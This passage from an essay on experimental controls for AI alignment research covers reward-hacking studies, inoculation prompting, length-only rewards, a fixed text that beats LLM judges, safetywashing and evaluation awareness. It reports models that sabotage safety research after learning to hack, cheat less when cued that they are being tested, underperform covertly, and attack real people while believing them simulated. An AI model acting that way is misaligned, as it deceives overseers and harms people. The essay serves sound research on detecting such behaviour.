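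Using one judge for every arm removes much of this problem, unless the judge makes more mistakes on one arm's answers. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that judges designed for Anthropic's Claude models flagged gibberish, confusion and evasive answers from open models. Reinforcement learning sometimes produces garbled text, so such a judge could report misalignment in a model that had only become less coherent. The study switched to a stricter judge that counts gibberish and confusion as aligned.

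A coherence threshold doesn't detect lost knowledge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a wrong answer on some tests may mean that the model has lost knowledge rather than become more deceptive. Testing ordinary knowledge in every arm would help distinguish the two. The judge that scores the final model should also differ from the one that supplied the training rewards, because the policy may have learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a different judge for evaluation after training models with GRPO on simulated user feedback, with three seeds for each model and environment.

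### Graders that reward wrong answers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether a reward alone can cause emergent misalignment. The researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini in code, health, legal advice and car maintenance. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions.

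Comparing the two graders shows that reinforcement learning on these prompts is not enough by itself to cause the misbehaviour. The researchers also tested whether the cause was erosion of safety training by repeating the experiment on a "helpful-only" o3-mini, trained without safety data. If erosion were the only cause, this version should have changed little, because it had little safety training to lose. It became more misaligned than the ordinary version, which is strong evidence that erosion is not the full explanation. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, with three seeds per dataset, the helpful-only and ordinary versions became misaligned to a similar degree.

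Later checkpoints were less coherent, so Wang and colleagues evaluated the latest checkpoint with at most 5% incoherent answers. This makes garbled text an unlikely explanation for the misbehaviour, but it also means the arms could have had different amounts of training.

The experiment had no random-reward arm. Like the reversed rewards for mathematics, the two graders show that the direction of the reward matters, but they do not show how much reinforcement learning would change the model if rewards were random. In an invented example, 1% of the untrained model's answers are misaligned, and the rate rises to 20% after rewards for wrong answers, 2% after rewards for right answers and 8% after random rewards. The information in the wrong-answer reward would then account for 12 of the 19 extra percentage points. Comparing the wrong-answer arm with only the right-answer arm would suggest 18,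 an overestimate that could arise because rewarding right answers protects the model from damage that updates from random rewards cause.

### Models that learn to cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a reward through a flaw in the grader, for example by ending a program before its tests run. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models that learned to do this on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Preventing the hacking prevented the broader misbehaviour. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found a similar effect in some models, but not all, after supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant games a stated evaluation. Training on the paper's matched dataset, which contains no hacks, tests whether the conversations' subject and format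 are enough to cause the effect.

Three studies from 2026 tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning result with open models.

| Study | Models | Main comparison | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Same training with the hacks disabled | Some, but inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs* | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Same environment with its flaws patched | Clear increase |
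| Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | The models before training | Almost none |

Golechha and colleagues show how much seeds can matter. They first trained models on synthetic documents that described the hacks, then used reinforcement learning. In a test where the model can falsely accuse a colleague for its own benefit, two runs of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model failed 65% and 39% of the time. The control run, which had the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the increase in misalignment over that control was less clearly significant than the increase over the untrained model.

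In the experiments where the prompt described the hacks, the no-hack run had a KL penalty of 0.02, but some of the hacking runs had none. The researchers saw more misalignment without the penalty, so the no-hack run is a matched control only for the hacking runs with the same penalty.

Jose and Stastny used five runs per arm for their main comparison and four for models that had first read documents presenting hacking as acceptable. The documents did not prevent misalignment. After learning to hack, the models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure, while the other models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 (p = 0.008, the smallest possible value with this many runs). But the documents had already raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so the final scores do not measure the effect of hacking alone.

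A null result needs evidence that the experiment could have detected the effect. After reinforcement learning, Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated often, even in unfamiliar environments, but scored near zero on tests of broad misbehaviour. Both models became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, which is some evidence that the experiment could have detected misalignment. One reader of their post suggested testing with the training prompts, in case the misalignment appeared only with those prompts. Another reported knowing of several earlier attempts to cause emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning that had failed and were never published. If so, the published studies overstate how reliably reinforcement learning causes it.

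### What a random-reward arm would add

None of these three studies includes a random-reward or shuffled-reward arm. Disabling the hacks controls well for the prompts and the software, but the control arm probably gets much less training. Golechha and colleagues chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. When hacking is impossible, nearly every rollout fails, so most groups tie and the program skips them. A model that is learning to hack gets many groups with both successes and failures, which the program does train on. In Jose and Stastny's environment, the tests are wrong. If the patched version keeps those tests, an honest solution can't pass, and that arm is close to a null-reward arm.

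A yoked control would receive the rewards from a run that learns to hack, on the same prompts but in random order within each group. This would give the control model equally many and equally large updates without consistently rewarding it for cheating. Shuffling the control model's own rewards within each group wouldn't match the updates, because if the model doesn't learn to hack, most of its groups would still have tied rewards and so provide no training signal.

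If the yoked model became equally misaligned, the amount of training alone could explain the effect. If only the hacking model became misaligned, the cause would have to involve what the reward favoured. The experimenter should still log how often the yoked model cheats, because the prompts may describe the hacks and random updates could strengthen hacking by chance. Running both arms on a helpful-only model would show how much the effect depends on safety training.

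### When such an arm adds little

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: that a behaviour occurs under stated conditions, that it has harmful consequences, and that a particular factor causes it. A claim of the first kind is an *existence claim*. If researchers claim only that a model can attempt blackmail after training on hackable coding tasks, a random-reward arm adds little. Even if random rewards had the same effect, the model would still have attempted blackmail, and developers would need to know about it. Gupta and colleagues accept that evidence of the first kind can justify monitoring and further investigation.

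To show that training can cause a misbehaviour, researchers need to test the untrained model and check the judge. Yudelson and Ivanov found that the untrained Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed a test in which a model can sabotage plans to monitor it, so the same failure after training was not evidence that training had caused the failure. A single run can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often the training produces it.

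The need for placebos grows as the claim becomes more specific:

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| This training can produce a model that misbehaves | The untrained model, with the same tests and judge |
| The misbehaviour comes from bad examples and not from fine-tuning in general | Harmless but unusual examples that change the model by a similar amount |
| The reward's content causes it | A random reward with matched updates |
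| Learning to hack causes it | The same training with hacks disabled, plus a yoked random reward |

### Irrelevant prompts as placebos for inoculation

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent a bad trait from spreading by asking for it during training. For example, a developer fine-tunes a model on insecure code under a system prompt that describes it as a malicious assistant, then removes the prompt before use. Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. The proposed explanation is that if the prompt already produces the bad behaviour, training makes smaller changes to how the model behaves without it.

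A simpler explanation is that any fixed prompt would have the same effect, because the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees the sentence that accompanied the training examples, whatever that sentence means. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this *conditionalization* and tests it across seven set-ups. Its placebo prompts included the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise.

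In models trained on insecure code, one such irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. So did training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with a different neutral one. When the researchers replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, the benefit disappeared. In another set-up, which trained models to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither habit. The results are uncertain because each condition had only one training seed. Still, part of the benefit of inoculation evidently comes from changing the prompt between training and testing.

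Other evidence suggests that the meaning of the prompt also matters. According to Anthropic's summary of work by Wichers and colleagues, irrelevant changes to the training prompt had a much smaller effect than asking for the bad behaviour. In one of their experiments, on flattering agreement with the user, instructions that did not increase flattery in the untrained model also failed as inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts.

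Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still cheated but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues compared six training prompts, including a neutral one, and on two tests they saw the most misalignment after training with inoculation prompts. They trained only one model per prompt, so chance could explain that result.

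Inoculation can also fail to prevent the misbehaviour under some prompts. Tan and colleagues could bring it back by telling the trained model that it was evil, and to some degree just by mentioning code. Dubiński and colleagues found that a harmless prompt could do the same if its form resembled that of the inoculation prompt, even when its meaning was the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own responses.

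A sound test of inoculation keeps the training examples and their order fixed and changes only the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) comes close, using the same requests, responses and frequencies in each condition, with three seeds. The placebos should include several irrelevant prompts of the same length as the inoculation prompt, because a long prompt might interfere with learning in general. The experimenter should test every model with no prompt, with its own training prompt and with similar prompts, and check that the model still learned the skill the data was meant to teach. If an irrelevant prompt suppresses the misbehaviour as well as the inoculation prompt does, the effect doesn't come from the request for bad behaviour.

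## Controls for the claim that training made a model safer

A model that misbehaves less often after alignment training may have learned what its developers intended. It may also have started refusing more requests of every kind, writing longer answers that a judge prefers, or recognising when it is being tested. Changes in general capability can also raise or lower safety scores. Most of these explanations can be tested with a control that takes far fewer resources than another training run.

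### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any test that counts only harmful answers. In *Safety Offset Learning*, the control arms trained models on refusals, and the researchers could not tell whether these models had stayed safe or had lost the ability to respond selectively. The refusal arms also used only 1 and 154 distinct target texts, compared with 1,000 in the arm trained on answers, so the variety of the texts could also explain any difference. The researchers call the control unresolved and suggest writing varied refusals for every prompt.

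Including harmless cases helps only if the metric gives credit for them. R-Judge is a set of 571 records of agents' actions, of which 52.7% are unsafe, and a model has to label each one. Its headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records found). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records, π, so

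$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} \approx 0.690$$

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this constant answer scored higher than five of 21 real models, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the constant answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

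A simple two-sided measure of refusal is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Suppose training raises the refusal rate from 60% to 95% on harmful requests and from 5% to 60% on harmless ones. The usual safety score improves by 35 points, but the difference falls from 55 points to 35, so the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones, for example by asking how to "kill" a computer process.

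A *refusal-only reward*, which rewards any refusal regardless of the request, is the equivalent of the format-only reward in mathematics. If a model trained with it scores as well on a test as one trained with the real safety reward, that test can't show that the model learned which requests to refuse. Researchers should also report how harmful the model's answers are when it doesn't refuse, because the refusal rate and the harmfulness of those answers can change separately. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence against harmful fine-tuning with two settings that trade safer content against keeping the model's refusals.

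### Rewards for length alone

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the policy to score well with it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only an answer's length:

$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three helpfulness datasets, and simulated judges compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning on 500 prompts. As a further control, they sampled eight answers from the earlier model and kept the longest.

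| Dataset | Length before (tokens) | Learned reward: length, win rate | Length-only reward: length, win rate | Longest of eight: length, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | 100 | 230, 58% | 118, 56% | 141, 48% |
| Stack, technical questions | 203 | 257, 58% | 252, 59% | 249, 57% |
| RLCD, conversations | 59 | 94, 63% | 98, 64% | 117, 52% |

A win rate near 58% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two rewards are indistinguishable on every dataset. The WebGPT results don't fit the obvious explanation that judges like long answers. The length-only reward nearly matched the learned reward with answers about half as long, while picking the longest of eight answers produced more text and no gain. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides the answers' length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by keeping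 the policy away from repetitive text. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

The researchers also compared the learned reward for answers of similar length before and after training. In this comparison, 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The preference data seems to be part of the cause. After they balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

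Benchmark makers have since introduced length-controlled win rates, which adjust the result statistically for answer length. This removes one advantage of long answers, but researchers have still exploited the adjusted rate with a model that gives the same short reply to everything.

### A placebo for the judge

A *null model* returns one fixed text whatever the request. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted such models to three chat benchmarks on which a GPT-4 model acts as the judge. Fixed texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A text designed to confuse the judge did far better:

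| Benchmark | Null model | Best real model listed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% (verified entries) |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 76.9% before the length correction, which raised the figure because the text was short.

No ordinary model would write that text by accident, so the result doesn't invalidate the rankings of real models, and newer judges may well resist the text. The result matters more for reinforcement learning, because a judge that rejects simple placebos before training may still accept the answers the policy has found by the end of training.

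An experimenter can test a safety judge on a standard refusal, a polite paragraph about the importance of safety, a long and polished answer to another question, and gibberish. Another easy control is to shuffle both the trained and untrained models' answers among the prompts in the same way, then score them again. If the trained model keeps most of its gain over the untrained one, the judge is mainly rewarding style. The judge's version has to stay fixed throughout. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, scores often vary with the evaluator's version, the random seed and the wording of the prompt.

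### Capability as a confounder

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to identify them. They collected scores for 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, put the scores on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variance and gave each model a single capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test followed their ranking on capability.

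| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text games that reward harmful choices | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 0.68. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore measured little that an ordinary capability test would not. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety. The negative figure for sycophancy means that more capable models flattered users more, so a method that reduced flattery while raising capability would go against the trend.

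How closely a safety score correlates with general knowledge depends on the metric as well as the test. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between balanced accuracy and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation with MMLU was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe.

A weak model can also look safe because it is unable to do harm. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each one they complete. Its scorer records refusals separately but leaves that record out of the safety score, so a refusal and a failed attempt can get the same score. Llama-3.1-8B scored safest of 18 models on this test and had the second-lowest score on a set of graduate-level science questions. It may have refused many tasks, failed many, or both. Giving each model a harmless version of every task, with the same tools and number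 of steps, would help distinguish these explanations.

Correlations across models are unreliable when there are few models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Capability doesn't explain every safety score. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, with no clear trend by capability. The institute suggests that the details of training matter more.

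These correlations don't show why a particular training run improved a safety score. To investigate that, researchers should measure capability before and after training in every arm. A stronger control is an arm trained with the same compute on ordinary tasks with no safety content. If TruthfulQA scores rise as much in that arm, the safety data wasn't needed for the gain. The gain may still be useful, since it's better for a model to have fewer misconceptions.

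The same problem of attribution affects judgements about a whole model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, first because they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

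This was an expert judgement, not an experiment. METR relied solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. If the judgement is right, the risk is low now but wouldn't stay low for a more capable successor with the same alignment training.

### When the model suspects a test

Training can reduce measured misbehaviour just by making a model better at spotting tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't, and training raises its rate of suspicion from 40% to 90% without changing either figure. The measured rate before and after training is then

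$$0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 12.8\%, \qquad 0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$$

Misbehaviour seems to have fallen by 70%, but the model behaves no better in real use.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test of alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the drop. The rates also compare each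 model only with itself before training, so they don't separate the effect of the rules' content from the effect of further training in general.

A test in November 2026 shows how large the effect of awareness might be in newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment that tempts models to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

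| Model | Cheating without the line (%) | Cheating with the line (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 | −4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 | −27 |

The newer version looks 23 points better without the line and 46 points better with it, so half of the apparent improvement in an obvious test would come from the announcement. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it seemed the most revealing of several changes tried on earlier models. The line may also prompt the model to behave well whether or not it believes it is in a test. Trying a second line of similar length that mentions good behaviour but no benchmark would help separate the effect of this hint from the effect of believing it is in a test.

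peralice also tried an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have exploitable flaws. Fable 5.2 cheated on it, even though it had cheated in only about 10% of attempts on a benchmark of deliberate temptations, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. One task can't settle the matter, but it suggests that part of the lead on the benchmark comes from recognising planted temptations.

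Suspicion of this kind has become common. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations, to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, and objects that Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

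A model's belief that it is in a simulation can accompany worse behaviour as well as better. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

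According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of training or because they were aware of being evaluated. More generally, Cotra says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game alignment benchmarks.

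To help test whether training made a model safer, an experimenter can run every arm with and without cues that reveal the test. The effect of training measured without those cues is the better estimate of its effect in real use. Dropping the transcripts in which the model mentions that it may be in a test is a poor substitute, because the model may detect a test without mentioning it, and the remaining transcripts may come from easier or less tempting situations. Tasks taken from real use, with their original flaws, avoid some of the cues that researchers introduce when they write tempting situations themselves.

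### Alignment studies that ran control arms

Several alignment papers from 2026 matched at least part of the training procedure. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on refusals they wrote themselves. Its main comparisons used each rival method's original settings, so the amounts of training data differed. To control for this, *ThinkSafe* also retrained one rival, SafePath, on the same prompts. SafePath teaches a model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a short sentence on safety. After this retraining, SafePath's average rate of harmful answers was 11.5%, against 4.5% for ThinkSafe, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But SafePath is also a safety treatment, so the comparison can't show what the same amount of training on neutral data would have done.

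*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes a control that is closer to a placebo. The method first trains a model on documents that give meaning to an invented token, then fine-tunes it on risky advice under system prompts containing that token. One control arm gets the same fine-tuning but skips the training on documents, so the token has no learned meaning. If this arm did as well as the full method, the system prompt alone could explain the benefit, just as irrelevant prompts explained part of the benefit in the earlier work on inoculation.

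*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* asked whether large chat models resist learning harmful behaviour because of their size or because of their safety training. It applied the same GRPO training to two base models with 7 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families, and to their instruction-tuned versions. It attributes the resistance to safety training, which makes harmful responses so rare that the policy seldom samples one to reinforce. The comparison rules out size as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate safety training, because instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow requests and answer in a certain format.

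*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, a study outside safety, uses a stricter design. All arms share the same prompts, vocabulary, number and order of examples, optimiser and number of updates. They differ only in the label attached to each prompt. The strictest control also keeps the count of every chosen word the same, so the model can't gain just by learning which words are frequent. This approach would also suit safety data in which a model chooses between two actions. For some datasets, no set of labels meets all the conditions, so an ordinary shuffle is needed instead.

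### Which controls a safety claim needs

A claim about what made a model safer needs more controls than a claim about how the model behaves. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how it will behave, and a model that is harmless because it is incapable is still harmless for now. A paper that recommends a training method needs to show that the method caused the improvement. Repeating a leading model's final training with a placebo reward would usually cost too much, but a developer can run the placebo on a smaller model and test the large one for refusals, capability and awareness.

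In the table, a control is "required" if nobody should accept the claim without it. Every claim also needs results on the same tests from the model before training, and claims about a training method need enough seeds to detect the effect.

| Safety claim | Required controls | Optional because of cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests more reliably | Similar but harmless requests; the score of a constant refusal | An arm with a refusal-only reward |
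| A judge rates the answers as safer or better | Fixed and mismatched answers given to the judge; comparison at equal length; a judge not used in training | An arm with a length-only reward; human ratings |
| The method improves safety and not just capability | Capability scores for every arm; harmless versions of agent tasks | An arm with the same compute spent on ordinary tasks |
| The content of the safety data or reward caused the improvement | A placebo arm with matched updates | A second model family; exact matching of word counts |
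| The model schemes or cheats less in real use | Tests with and without cues that reveal them; rates of suspicion in every arm; some tasks from real use | Changing the model's awareness through its internal activations; long-term monitoring of real use |
| The risk from a particular model is low | Separate evidence on capability, safeguards and alignment training; outside review of that evidence | A placebo run at full scale |
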